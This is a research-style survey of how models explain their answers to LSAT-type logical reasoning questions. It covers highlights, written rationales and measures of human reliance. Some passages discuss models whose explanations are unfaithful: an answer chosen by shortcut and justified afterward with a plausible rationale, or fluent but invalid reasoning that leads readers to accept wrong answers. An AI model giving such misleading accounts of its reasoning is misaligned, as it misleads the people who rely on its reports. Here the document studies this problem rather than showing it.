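# Natural-language explanations of model answers on logical reasoning questions

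## Logical reasoning questions and the ways to explain an answer

A natural-language explanation is a justification for an answer, written in ordinary sentences by a machine-learning model or a human expert. Researchers also call it a free-text rationale or a narrative explanation, and a plainer name is "written explanation". Models that classify text have often come with a simpler kind of explanation called a highlight, which marks the input words that mattered most to the answer. Language models can now produce a paragraph of reasons for almost any answer, right or wrong, so the reader has to decide whether the reasons are sound.

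Logical reasoning questions are well suited to studying natural-language explanations of model answers. They are multiple-choice questions whose answer follows from the structure of a short argument and requires no specialist knowledge. A reader can check an explanation using only the text of the question, and the examiners have already set the correct option. The best-known examples come from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an entrance exam for law schools in the United States.

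### The parts of a question

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) sets the test. According to *Logical Reasoning*, LSAC's guide for test takers, the arguments come from sources such as newspapers, magazines, advertisements and everyday conversation, and few concern law. Each item has a short passage, a question about it and a list of options. Test takers should know what a premise is (a statement offered as support), what a conclusion is (the statement it supports) and what an assumption is (an unstated premise), but they don't need technical terms such as "syllogism". One section of the April 2025 test, reprinted in LSAC's *Disclosure Booklet* (2025), has 25 questions with five options each and a 35-minute limit. Under the directions, test takers choose the best option, because several may seem to answer the question. In this report, a candidate answer is any of the options, right or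 wrong.

A few types of question recur, and LSAC's *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions* has an example of each:

- **Flaw** questions ask what is wrong with the argument. In one, a political scientist concludes that democracy does not promote political freedom, since some democracies became oppressive and some despotisms left their subjects free. The error is to overlook that democracy could promote freedom without guaranteeing it or being indispensable to it.
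- **Assumption** questions ask for the missing premise. Archaeologists find the bones of a human ancestor in the sediment of a lake that dried up one and a half million years ago, and the argument concludes that such ancestors lived there while the lake existed. It requires that the bones were already in the sediment when the lake dried up. If they arrived later, the conclusion loses its support.
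- **Strengthen** and **weaken** questions ask which new fact would help or harm the argument. Astronomers have found no neutron star after a supernova in 1987, so, the argument runs, the theory that predicts one is wrong. It becomes stronger if their instruments have detected neutron stars much farther away.
- **Inference** questions ask what follows from the passage. After a bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, engineers gave up their old rules of thumb. It follows that those rules could not fully assure the safety of bridges under construction. It does not follow that finished bridges were unsafe for the public, which is one of the wrong options.

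### ReClor and LogiQA

Two datasets published in 2020 brought such questions to machine learning. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) collected 6,138 questions from the LSAT and from the GMAT, an entrance exam for business schools. To comply with copyright law, the researchers randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four of the original five. The types described above make up 57% of the questions in its test set. Ten graduate students answered ten questions each and averaged 63%. The best model trained on ReClor alone reached 56%, and 65% after extra training on school reading exams.

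Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *LogiQA*, took 8,678 questions from China's national civil service exam and had professional translators put them into English. Three postgraduate students averaged 86%, while the best model scored 35%. The dataset has since grown to 15,937 entries in Chinese and English, according to the survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Models have since improved, and Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reports models that answer every question on an LSAT correctly.

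ReClor records the correct option for each question but doesn't explain why it is correct. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) converted the dataset to a common format and had to leave the explanation field empty. Anyone who wants to study written explanations of these questions therefore has to get them from experts or from a model. LSAC's sample questions, by contrast, come with a paragraph on every option, including the wrong ones.

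### A worked example

The following question, about an invented drug, is of the flaw type and has four options, as in ReClor.

> Every approved drug has passed a safety trial. Veltrin has passed a safety trial. So Veltrin is an approved drug.
>
> The reasoning is flawed because it
>
> (A) treats a condition needed for approval as if it were enough
>
> (B) treats a condition that is enough for approval as if it were needed
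>
> (C) assumes that safety trials are reliable
>
> (D) generalises from one case

The right answer is A. A condition is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome cannot occur without it, and *sufficient* if it guarantees the outcome. In the notation of logic, "P → Q" means "if P, then Q". It makes P sufficient for Q and Q necessary for P. The first premise of the Veltrin argument has this form:

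approved → passed a safety trial

Passing is thus necessary for approval. The conclusion would follow only from the reverse:

passed a safety trial → approved

Nothing in the passage supports the reverse. If Veltrin is safe but does not treat the disease, and the regulator refuses it for that reason, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The first premise does imply its contrapositive, that a drug that has not passed a trial is not approved, but this does not apply to a drug that has passed.

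Option B describes the opposite mistake. Suppose someone argues that every drug that has passed a safety trial is approved, and that Veltrin has not passed one, so it is not approved. Passing is enough for approval, but the arguer wrongly assumes it is also required. A real question in ReClor tests for this error. The arguer in its passage claims that if the purpose of laws is to make people happy, we have a basis for criticising them, and concludes that if that is not their purpose, we have no such basis.

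B concerns conditions that are sufficient *for approval*, and the Veltrin passage contains none. In the passage, approval is itself a sufficient condition, since it guarantees that a drug has passed a trial. B is also tempting because it mentions both sufficient and necessary conditions, and a hurried reader may notice only that the argument confuses the two.

C is wrong because the conclusion is about whether Veltrin is approved, and the gap in the argument would remain even if every trial were perfectly reliable. D is wrong because the argument applies a general rule to a single drug, whereas a generalisation infers a rule from cases.

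### Four things a model could show the reader

The shortest response a model can give is the **bare answer**, a letter such as A with no explanation. A reader who chose B learns that the model's answer is different, but not why.

It can also show **probabilities** over the options. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text*, describe how models of the ReClor period arrived at them. The model reads the passage and the question together with one option at a time and computes a score *s* for each option. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

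p(option i) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s_A) + exp(s_B) + exp(s_C) + exp(s_D)]

For example, hypothetical scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would give probabilities of 64% for A, 24% for B, 9% for C and 3% for D. The reader can see that B was the runner-up and that the model was far from certain. But the probabilities give no reason to prefer A, and they help only if the model is right more often when it gives its answer a higher probability.

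**Highlights** mark parts of the passage, for instance like this:

> Every **approved** drug has **passed a safety trial**. Veltrin has **passed a safety trial**. So Veltrin is an **approved** drug.

These are plausible words to mark, since the argument is about approval and trials. But the same words could be marked if the first sentence read "Every drug that has passed a safety trial is approved", and the argument would then have no flaw. Wang and colleagues reversed, negated or deleted conditional statements to make passages that look alike but differ in logic, and trained a model to tell them apart. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used highlights for product reviews but written explanations for LSAT questions, reasoning that highlighting might not make a contradiction visible.

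A **written explanation** can state the relation between the marked words. A sound one for A might read:

> Every approved drug has passed a safety trial, so passing is needed for approval. It may not be enough, because a regulator could refuse a safe drug that does not work. The argument concludes that Veltrin is approved merely because it has passed, so it treats something needed for approval as if it were enough, which is option A.

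A model that had answered B could write with equal ease:

> Every approved drug has passed a safety trial, so passing a trial is enough to secure approval. The argument then treats Veltrin's trial as necessary for approval, although a drug might qualify in other ways. It mistakes a sufficient condition for a necessary one, which is option B.

The explanation for B goes wrong in its second sentence, which starts with the passage's premise and ends by reversing it. The third sentence also contradicts the passage, which rules out approval without a trial. A reader can catch the reversal quickly by supposing that passing is enough for approval. It would then follow that Veltrin is approved, and the argument would have no flaw. A reader who skips this check could miss the mistake, because the explanation is four tidy sentences that use the right vocabulary and end with the option's wording.

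*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these forms on LSAT questions: the bare answer, probabilities, and written explanations, with one version written by a language model and another by experts.

### Validity, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good or bad in three separate respects. *Validity* is whether the answer follows from the passage by the steps the explanation gives. *Faithfulness* is whether the explanation reports what in fact led the model to its answer. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is valid or faithful. (Logicians also apply "valid" to arguments. The Veltrin argument is invalid in their sense, and the explanation for A is a valid account of why.)

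The explanation for A is valid, and most readers would probably find it plausible. But they cannot tell from the text whether it is faithful, because a model can reach A without following the argument. Yu and colleagues trained five language models on ReClor's options alone, with the passage and the question removed. The models averaged between 42% and 43%, compared with 25% for guessing, because the wording of the options gave away some answers. Right options in ReClor are slightly longer on average than wrong ones, and a few words, such as "motive", appear in right options unusually often. To separate out questions that can be answered this way, the researchers trained each model four times from different random starting points and set aside the 440 of 1,000 test questions that at least one model got right all four times.

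Those models only picked options and didn't write explanations. A model that does write them could have the same habits. It could choose A because options about necessary and sufficient conditions are often right in flaw questions, and then write the explanation above, in which every step is correct but none is the reason for the choice. The habit would show on questions where such an option is wrong. For example, a flaw question in the April 2025 LSAT includes the wrong option that the argument "takes a necessary condition for a toy's being unsafe to be a sufficient condition".

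The explanation for B is invalid, but it may be perfectly faithful. If the model did reverse the first premise, the explanation's second sentence describes exactly that mistake, so a careful reader can find it and reject the answer. A less careful reader may be misled because the explanation sounds plausible. Cohen and colleagues warn that fluent but incorrect rationales may hide a model's errors.

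An explanation can also be valid but unpersuasive. "P → Q and Q do not entail P, hence A" is valid and will persuade few people who have not studied logic. "A, because safety trials sometimes miss side effects" gives the correct answer but is invalid, because the reason is irrelevant. When grading models' reasoning, Ku likewise treats reaching the right letter and reasoning one's way to it as independent properties, whereas an LSAT score measures only whether the letter is right.

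### Measuring the reader and the model together

Researchers who test explanations on people usually want to know whether people decide better with the model's help. *Over-reliance* is following the model when it is wrong, as when a reader sees an explanation for B, a wrong answer, and chooses B. The opposite failure is rejecting the model's answer when it is right.

The most demanding standard is *complementary performance*, which Bansal and colleagues define as a person and model together being more accurate than either alone. A model's help can make people more accurate without meeting this standard. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues that Bansal and colleagues cite, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with a model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition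 Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, use "augmentation" for when people do better than they would unaided and "synergy" for when the pair also does better than the model alone.

Cohen and colleagues define two rates that describe how readers treat the model's answers. The *agreement rate*, g, is the share of the model's correct answers that readers adopt. The *recovery rate*, r, is the share of the model's wrong answers on which readers reject the model and choose the correct option. A reader who distrusts the explanation for a wrong answer, B, but chooses another wrong answer, C, has avoided over-reliance but does not count toward the recovery rate.

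If a is the model's accuracy, the accuracy of readers and model together is

team accuracy = a × g + (1 − a) × r

Since only one option is correct, the reader can be right only by adopting the model's answer when it is right, or by recovering and choosing the correct option when the model is wrong. The formula weights the adoption rate by the share of questions the model gets right, and the recovery rate by the share it gets wrong.

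Take 100 questions and a model that answers 70 correctly, so that a = 0.7, with g = 0.9 and r = 0.3. Readers adopt 63 of the 70 correct answers and recover on 9 of the 30 wrong ones:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72

The team scores 72%, two points above the model, because readers correct nine of the model's wrong answers but change seven of its right answers to wrong ones. If readers alone would score 60%, this is complementary performance. In general, the team beats the model only when readers correct more answers than they make wrong, that is, when (1 − a) × r is greater than a × (1 − g).

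An explanation that only makes readers more willing to agree raises g and lowers r. If readers follow the model every time, g is 1, r is 0, and the team is exactly as accurate as the model. Otherwise, the effect on accuracy depends on a. With a model that is right 70% of the time, raising the agreement rate by five points adds 3.5 points to team accuracy, and the recovery rate would have to fall by nearly twelve points to cancel that gain. Team accuracy can therefore rise while readers become worse at catching the model's mistakes.

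## Highlighting the text, and why it does not show logical relations (2016 to 2020)

Two papers from 2016 set out the main ways to produce a highlight. LIME tests a trained model by deleting words from its input. Select-then-predict models pick out a few words and answer from those words alone.

### LIME: deleting words and recording the change

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain any classifier without looking inside it. It explains one answer at a time. For a text, it works as follows:

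1. List the distinct words in the text. Code each word as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, so that the original text is a row of ones.
2. Make a large number of copies of the text, deleting words at random from each.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output, for instance the probability of option A.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that copies with few deletions count for more.
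5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded outputs from the ones and zeros, using at most K words.
6. Mark those K words in the text. Colours can separate the words that raised the output from those that lowered it.

The formula in step 5 simply adds up a weight for each word that is present:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Here z is the row of ones and zeros for a copy. LIME looks for the word weights w that make the following sum over all copies as small as possible, where f(z) is the model's actual output and π(z) is the closeness weight:

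Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The closeness weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The Veltrin passage has twelve distinct words. Under cosine distance, which Ribeiro and colleagues suggest for text, a copy that keeps m of them is at a distance of 1 − √(m/12). If σ is 0.25, a value chosen here for illustration, a copy that keeps nine words has a weight of 0.75 and a copy that keeps three has a weight of 0.02.

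LIME is good at exposing a model that relies on the wrong words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was 94% accurate, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the post headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

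Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same text may mark different words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) names this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's output, although Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to it. A more basic limit, which they acknowledge, is that there may be no linear formula that faithfully describes a model's output if that output is far from linear even for texts close to the original.

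### Models that select words and answer from them

LIME's formula is an approximation, so the marked words may not be the ones the model used. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, avoided this problem by building the selection into the model. Their model has a generator, which takes the whole text and selects which words to keep, and an encoder, which makes the prediction from only those words.

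They trained the two parts together on beer reviews, in which customers had rated a beer's appearance, smell and other aspects. Nobody told the model which words to select. Training instead minimised a cost with three terms:

cost = squared prediction error + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

The error term requires the selected words to be enough for a good prediction. The λ₁ term keeps the selection short, and the λ₂ term favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. For a review that gave a beer five stars for its look, the right selection is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

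To check the selections, Lei and colleagues used 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspect it discussed. When the model rated appearance, it selected 14% of the words, and 96% of those were in sentences about appearance. A model that used attention weights (the weights a neural network gives to each word) selected about as many words, and 81% of those were in sentences about appearance.

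A reader of such a highlight knows that the encoder received only the marked words. But the generator also received the unmarked words, and the highlight does not show why it chose the marked ones.

### Why marked words do not show a relation

Beer reviews suit both methods because single phrases indicate the rating. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, argue that word highlights work where each class has its own vocabulary, and help less with fake reviews, which use much the same words as genuine ones. In their evaluation, 166 people compared word highlights with explanations that a language model wrote based on cues people use to judge reviews. The written explanations scored better on understandability, perceived trust and persuasiveness, among other qualities. These scores measure plausibility and don't show whether anyone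 became better at spotting fakes.

The options of a logical reasoning question can be even more similar in wording. In the Veltrin question, option A is "treats a condition needed for approval as if it were enough" and option B is "treats a condition that is enough for approval as if it were needed". B contains every word of A, plus "that" and "is". The reader can tell only from the word order whether the arguer mistook a necessary condition for a sufficient one or the reverse.

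The passage has the same problem. A model that chose A and a model that chose B could both rely on "approved" and "passed a safety trial". Their highlights would then be identical, so a reader could not tell from them which model had read the first premise backwards.

LIME's procedure makes this worse in two ways. It treats "approved" in the premise and in the conclusion as a single feature, so it cannot separate the word's two roles. It also deletes words without reordering the rest, so none of the copies contains the reversed premise, "Every drug that has passed a safety trial is approved", and LIME never tests whether the model responds to the reversal.

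Contradiction causes a different difficulty, because it belongs to a pair of statements and to neither one alone. Suppose a text says that a shop is open on Sundays and, later, that it is closed on Sundays. One imaginary model detects the contradiction and outputs 1 only when both statements are present. Another imaginary model treats each statement as separate evidence and adds 0.5 for each. If LIME deletes whole statements, it records the following outputs:

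| Statements left in the text | Model that detects the contradiction | Model that adds up evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only "open" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only "closed" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If all four cases count equally and the linear formula may include a constant, the best fit gives each statement a weight of 0.5 for both models. The formulas differ only in the constant (−0.25 for the first model and 0 for the second), which highlighting does not show. With either model, the reader sees two equally bright statements and has to notice the contradiction without help.

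An argument can depend on an assumption that the passage does not state. In LSAC's question about bones in a dried-up lake, the argument requires that the bones were already in the sediment when the lake dried up. The passage does not mention this, so it has no words to highlight for it. A method could highlight the option that states the assumption, but that would only point to the candidate answer again, without explaining why the argument fails without the assumption.

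Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, make a similar argument about everyday inferences. In one of their examples, a sentence describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the claim is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The claim may be true, but it does not follow from the sentence. The written explanation is that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother". Highlighting those four words would not show that the implications fail.

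Even when people do the highlighting, the marks are a rough guide to their reasons. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) compared people's highlights with their written explanations. On average, the explanations included 57% of the highlighted words. People often highlighted whole clauses but discussed only a few of the words in them.

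### The sufficiency assumption and its test

Select-then-predict models depend on the *sufficiency assumption* that the selected words alone are enough to reach nearly the same prediction as the full input. Lei and colleagues also require the selection to be short, because they assume that a reader can interpret a short one.

A selection about a beer's colour can easily be both short and sufficient. The Veltrin argument is harder to shorten because option A depends on all three of its statements. The shortest selection that remains comfortably grammatical is "Every approved drug has passed. Veltrin has passed. So Veltrin is approved," which keeps 12 of the original 20 words. A selection of 14%, as in the beer reviews, would leave about three words, and no three words contain the argument. Highlighting most of the passage would be sufficient, but little more useful than telling the reader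 to read the passage.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether sufficiency holds for written explanations. They used CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with human-written explanations, and e-SNLI, which has explanations for pairs of sentences like the one about the swing. On each dataset, they trained one language model to answer from the explanation alone and another from the explanation and the original input. For CoS-E, both models also received the answer options. If an explanation is sufficient, adding the input should make no difference.

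| Dataset | Explanation alone | Explanation and input | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E, three options | 84.84% | 90.42% | 5.58 |
| CoS-E, five options | 68.63% | 80.84% | 12.21 |
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 98.72% | 1.05 |

The gains on CoS-E show that the explanations often left out something the model needed. One CoS-E question is about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. This gives background knowledge to someone who has read the question, but a model that sees only the explanation has to guess the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the small gain on e-SNLI to its creators having asked for self-contained explanations when they collected the dataset.

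The experiment shows that sufficiency is the wrong requirement for explanations of reasoning, because a good explanation can depend on the question it explains. A person answering an LSAT question has the passage on the screen and does not need an explanation that replaces it. Wiegreffe and colleagues also claim that highlights "necessarily fall short" on such tasks, but they support this with examples and argument, as the experiment did not use highlights.

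Researchers still use sufficiency for another purpose, to test faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies it to highlights on e-SNLI, checking whether a model's prediction changes when the model receives only the marked words. A related measure, comprehensiveness, checks whether the prediction changes when those words are removed. By these measures, the highlights were more faithful than random selections of the same number of words. A highlight can therefore correctly identify the words the model used without stating the relation between them. The paper also uses its highlights to generate written explanations.

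### What Bansal and colleagues said about LSAT questions

Bansal and colleagues questioned whether highlights suit logical reasoning, writing that "it is unclear how inline-highlights could be used to communicate logical constructs", with contradiction as their example. They gave this as a reason for their choice of format but did not test it.

The highlights on the beer and book reviews came from LIME. Of the systems the researchers tried, human judges had ranked LIME highest when it explained the kind of model used in the study. No participants saw highlights on an LSAT question, so the experiment cannot show whether text explanations work better than highlights. Comparing the review results with the LSAT results would not show this either, because the tasks differ in much more than explanation format. A review had two possible labels and took participants about 17 seconds, while an LSAT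 question had four options and took about a minute.

The argument above against highlights is strong for methods that score single words, but researchers have also tried highlighting larger units.

### Highlighting whole statements

A highlight could mark complete statements that a model has already linked to one another. *Logiformer* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a model for ReClor and LogiQA that works with such statements. The model splits the text into pieces called logical units, at punctuation and at about 100 connecting words such as "if", "unless" and "because". Where a connecting word joins a condition to a result, the model links the two with an arrow. It also marks units that contain a negation such as "not". It uses the resulting graph of the argument along with a second graph that links sentences with words in common.

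These arrows are just what a word highlight lacks, but the model can get them wrong. An example in the paper includes the statement that Bill will not go golfing unless Damien agrees to go too. On the usual reading, Damien's agreement is necessary:

Bill goes → Damien agrees

Xu and colleagues' formula for the passage reverses the arrow, so that it runs from Damien's agreement to Bill's going and makes the agreement sufficient. This is the same confusion as in the Veltrin argument. It matters because the passage goes on to say that Damien has decided not to go. On the usual reading, it follows that Bill will not go either, but no conclusion about Bill follows from the reversed formula.

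He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested logical-unit highlights on people. They trained Logiformer on ReClor and used its attention weights, which measure how strongly each unit draws on every other unit. They added up the attention each unit received from the others and highlighted the five units with the highest totals. These totals don't show which units the attention came from, so participants saw five marked statements without the links between them, the arrows or the negation marks.

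Of the experiment's 314 participants, 249 remained after the researchers excluded everyone who failed an attention check. Participants answered each question alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The questions came in two batches of six, and the advice was right on four in each batch. About half of the participants saw highlights in the passage and in the suggested option. Independently of this, about half received a tutorial between the batches, which told them when they were wrong and explained why. The researchers were mainly interested in people who overestimate their own ability, and they designed the tutorial to correct this.

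The highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or on how far participants relied on the advice. In the second batch, the test for an effect on accuracy gave p = 0.148, above the threshold of 0.0125 corrected for multiple tests. Participants' accuracy averaged 56.9% over the two batches, below the advice's 66.7%. Of those who saw the highlights, 28.3% rated them helpful or very helpful, and 57.2% rated them slightly or very slightly helpful.

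He and colleagues suggest that the highlights may have been hard to follow because readers still had to connect and interpret the units themselves. They propose turning the units into readable logical claims, which would amount to a written explanation. Their result is consistent with the argument that highlighting leaves readers to work out the logic, but does not prove it. They chose a sample size to detect a moderate effect, so they could have missed a small benefit, and no group received written reasons for the advice for comparison.

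Highlighting whole statements shows the reader which premise and conclusion the model drew on, while highlighting scattered words may not. The reader still cannot see the direction of a conditional or any unstated assumption.

Highlights could show more if they also displayed links between parts of the text. In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) observe that earlier highlights mostly marked single words or interactions between neighbouring words. They collected human annotations of links between phrases in different parts of the input, for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and developed a method for extracting such links from a model. In the shop example, a link between "open" and "closed" would show the reader where to look for the contradiction. In the Veltrin passage, a plain line between "approved"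 and "passed a safety trial" would fit both A and B. To distinguish them, the line would need an arrowhead and a label such as "guarantees", which would make it equivalent to a short sentence.

### Whether highlights mislead readers less

Another defence of highlights is that they might do less harm than written reasons, by persuading fewer people to accept wrong answers. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this from a tutoring task. Its 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied a verdict and, depending on the condition, a written reason, a highlight of the text that met the standard for good praise, or both. Each participant judged 20 responses per condition, and the AI's verdict was wrong on four of them.

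Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance (p = 0.004), while highlights did not (p = 0.482). Averaged over all participants, the rate at which people went wrong when the AI was wrong was:

| What participants saw | Wrong when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| No AI | 53% |
| Verdict only | 71% |
| Verdict and highlights | 72% |
| Verdict and written reason | 77% |
| Verdict, highlights and written reason | 78% |

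Most of the increase came from the verdict itself. Written reasons also made people less likely to reject a correct verdict, while highlights again had no significant effect. Neither format significantly changed overall accuracy, though both made people slower.

The study therefore suggests that highlights are a less persuasive format, at least for this task, but it doesn't establish that they are more informative, because the same pattern would appear if readers largely ignored them. The task also resembles beer reviews more than LSAT questions, because good praise tends to contain recognisable phrases about a student's effort.

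Highlights can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) added them to written reasoning, giving each fact in a model's solution the same colour as its source in the question. They asked 63 students to judge whether solutions to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes for each. With highlights, students took 47 seconds on average instead of 62. They recognised more of the correct solutions (84.5%, against 78.8% without highlights) but far fewer of the wrong ones (54.8%, against 72.2%). By these figures, highlights raise a student's overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to misleading citations, which also lead people to trust wrong answers. A matching colour shows that a fact is in the question, but the model may still have drawn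 the wrong conclusion from it.

The same thing happened with contracts. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) asked people with legal or administrative training whether a non-disclosure agreement supported a claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. This task is closer to an LSAT question than judging reviews is, because people have to work out how two texts are related. One group saw the model's prediction and later received feedback, and another also saw highlights of the most important words. When the model was right, people answered correctly 84.2% of the time without highlights and 87.0% with them. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 26.9% of the time without highlights and 14.8% with them, though probably on only a few dozen cases. The researchers concluded that highlights did not consistently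 reduce how often people followed the model when it was wrong or rejected its answer when it was right.

In a follow-up, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave participants only claims that the model had got wrong, and warned them that its answer was probably mistaken. The benefit participants reported most often was that highlights helped them find the relevant part of the contract. The model had often located the right evidence but misjudged what it meant for the claim. The researchers recommend telling readers that this can happen, so that they use the highlights to find the evidence and then decide for themselves whether it supports the claim.

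## The first written explanations and how they were scored (2018 to 2022)

A highlight doesn't show how the marked words are related. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to explain the relation in writing. The researchers started from SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise taken from an image caption, a hypothesis, and a label for whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Workers saw a pair with its label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote an explanation.

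In one pair, the premise is that an adult in black is holding a stick, and the hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. Highlighting "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" would mark both sides of the contradiction without stating it. The written explanation, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed," adds a step that neither sentence mentions, that holding something takes a hand. Workers had to reuse at least half of the words they had highlighted, but they also had to add others, because Camburu and colleagues believed that a correct explanation has to link the highlighted words.

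The researchers graded 1,000 of the explanations and found an error rate of nearly 10%. Some workers had filled in a template such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", which restates the label without giving a reason. The researchers searched the dataset for such templates and collected new explanations for the matches, which made up 11% of the total.

Shortcuts helped much less with explanations than with labels. Camburu and colleagues trained models on the hypotheses alone, much as Yu and colleagues later trained models on ReClor's options alone. Some words predict the label ("sleeping", for instance, is common in contradictions), and one model got 66 of 100 labels right. A model that wrote explanations from the hypotheses alone got only about 7 of 100 right.

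### Three ways to generate an explanation

In one design, a network first writes an explanation of the pair, and a second network chooses the label from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues' best version chose the right label for 81.7% of test pairs, compared with 84.0% for a similar model that wrote no explanations. They judged 64% of its explanations correct, and argued that the design gives more confidence that a right answer was reached for the right reasons.

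Kumar and Talukdar (2020) disagreed in *NILE*. To explain the correct label, the first network must already have identified it. The network can then pass the label on through the form of the sentence, since explanations of entailment and contradiction tend to follow different patterns. Camburu and colleagues had themselves found that a network could identify the label from a human-written explanation alone 96.8% of the time. The second network may therefore be recognising the type of sentence instead of using the reason it gives.

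Kumar and Talukdar's system writes one explanation for each label, and a second network then reads the pair and the explanations and picks a label. To test whether the content of the explanations mattered, they replaced each one with a random explanation of the same label from a different pair. In one version of the system, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the content hardly mattered. They then trained the network to score an explanation higher when it belonged to the pair. After that, the same swap cut accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, about the level of guessing among three labels.

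In another design, Camburu and colleagues had the model choose a label first and then write an explanation starting from that label. Its labels were almost exactly as accurate as those of the model without explanations, but only 35% of its explanations for correctly labelled pairs were right. The design may be able to produce better explanations, because the researchers selected the version with the best label accuracy without considering explanation quality. Better explanations would not resolve Kumar and Talukdar's objection that nothing ties the explanation to the reason the model chose the label.

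In *WT5?!* (2020), Narang, Roberts and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, to produce a single line of text with the label, the word "explanation" and then the reason. The largest version was 92.3% accurate on e-SNLI. On commonsense questions with three options, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a separate model recovered the correct answer from 62% of explanations produced this way, compared with 53% of explanations written before the answer and 85% of human-written ones.

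Producing the label and the reason together does not make the reason faithful. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Wiegreffe and colleagues add that a large model might learn to answer and to imitate human explanations as two separate skills.

### Templates that restate the answer

*Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision* (Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) studied explanations using a task closely related to the LSAT's strengthen and weaken questions. A model receives a premise, a hypothesis and a new fact, and has to explain why the fact makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, the hypothesis that a group is having a work meeting becomes more likely if the group turns out to be in a conference room.

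The researchers had no human-written explanations, so they collected candidates from language models and other automatic sources and kept the most promising tenth. They trained two kinds of model on these. One kind received the fact and whether it strengthened or weakened the hypothesis, and only had to explain the effect. The other had to produce the explanation along with either the fact or its effect.

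Crowd workers judged whether each explanation accounted for the fact's strengthening or weakening effect. For the best model that was given the effect, they accepted 47% of explanations for strengthening facts and 33% for weakening ones, out of 160 explanations in total. When models also had to produce the fact or its effect, the workers accepted no more than 8.5% of any model's explanations.

Brahman and colleagues found that all but about six of the 160 successful explanations fitted a handful of templates. Among the 94 for strengthening facts, 65% had the form "[fact] implies [hypothesis]" or the reverse, and another 15% described one as a rephrasing of the other. Among the 66 for weakening facts, 33% had the form "Something cannot be [fact] and [hypothesis] at the same time", and 32% were similar but used "if". A model can fill in such a template using only whether the fact strengthens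 or weakens the hypothesis, without understanding either sentence.

The template for weakening facts is also invalid in many cases, because it presents the new fact as contradicting the conclusion when the fact only reduces support for it. In LSAC's question about bones in a dried-up lake, the argument would be weaker if the bones had arrived after the lake disappeared. But human ancestors could still have lived there earlier, so the new fact and the conclusion can both be true.

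The researchers also examined 100 explanations that the crowd workers had rejected, 50 for each effect, and sorted them by type of error:

| Error | Strengthening facts | Weakening facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only one of several steps needed | 4% | 44% |
| Fills in a template but makes no sense | 20% | 14% |
| Wrong about what must come before or after an event | 0% | 28% |
| Uses the wrong part of a sentence | 16% | 8% |
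| Repeats a term as its own definition | 22% | 0% |
| Chooses the wrong template | 18% | 0% |
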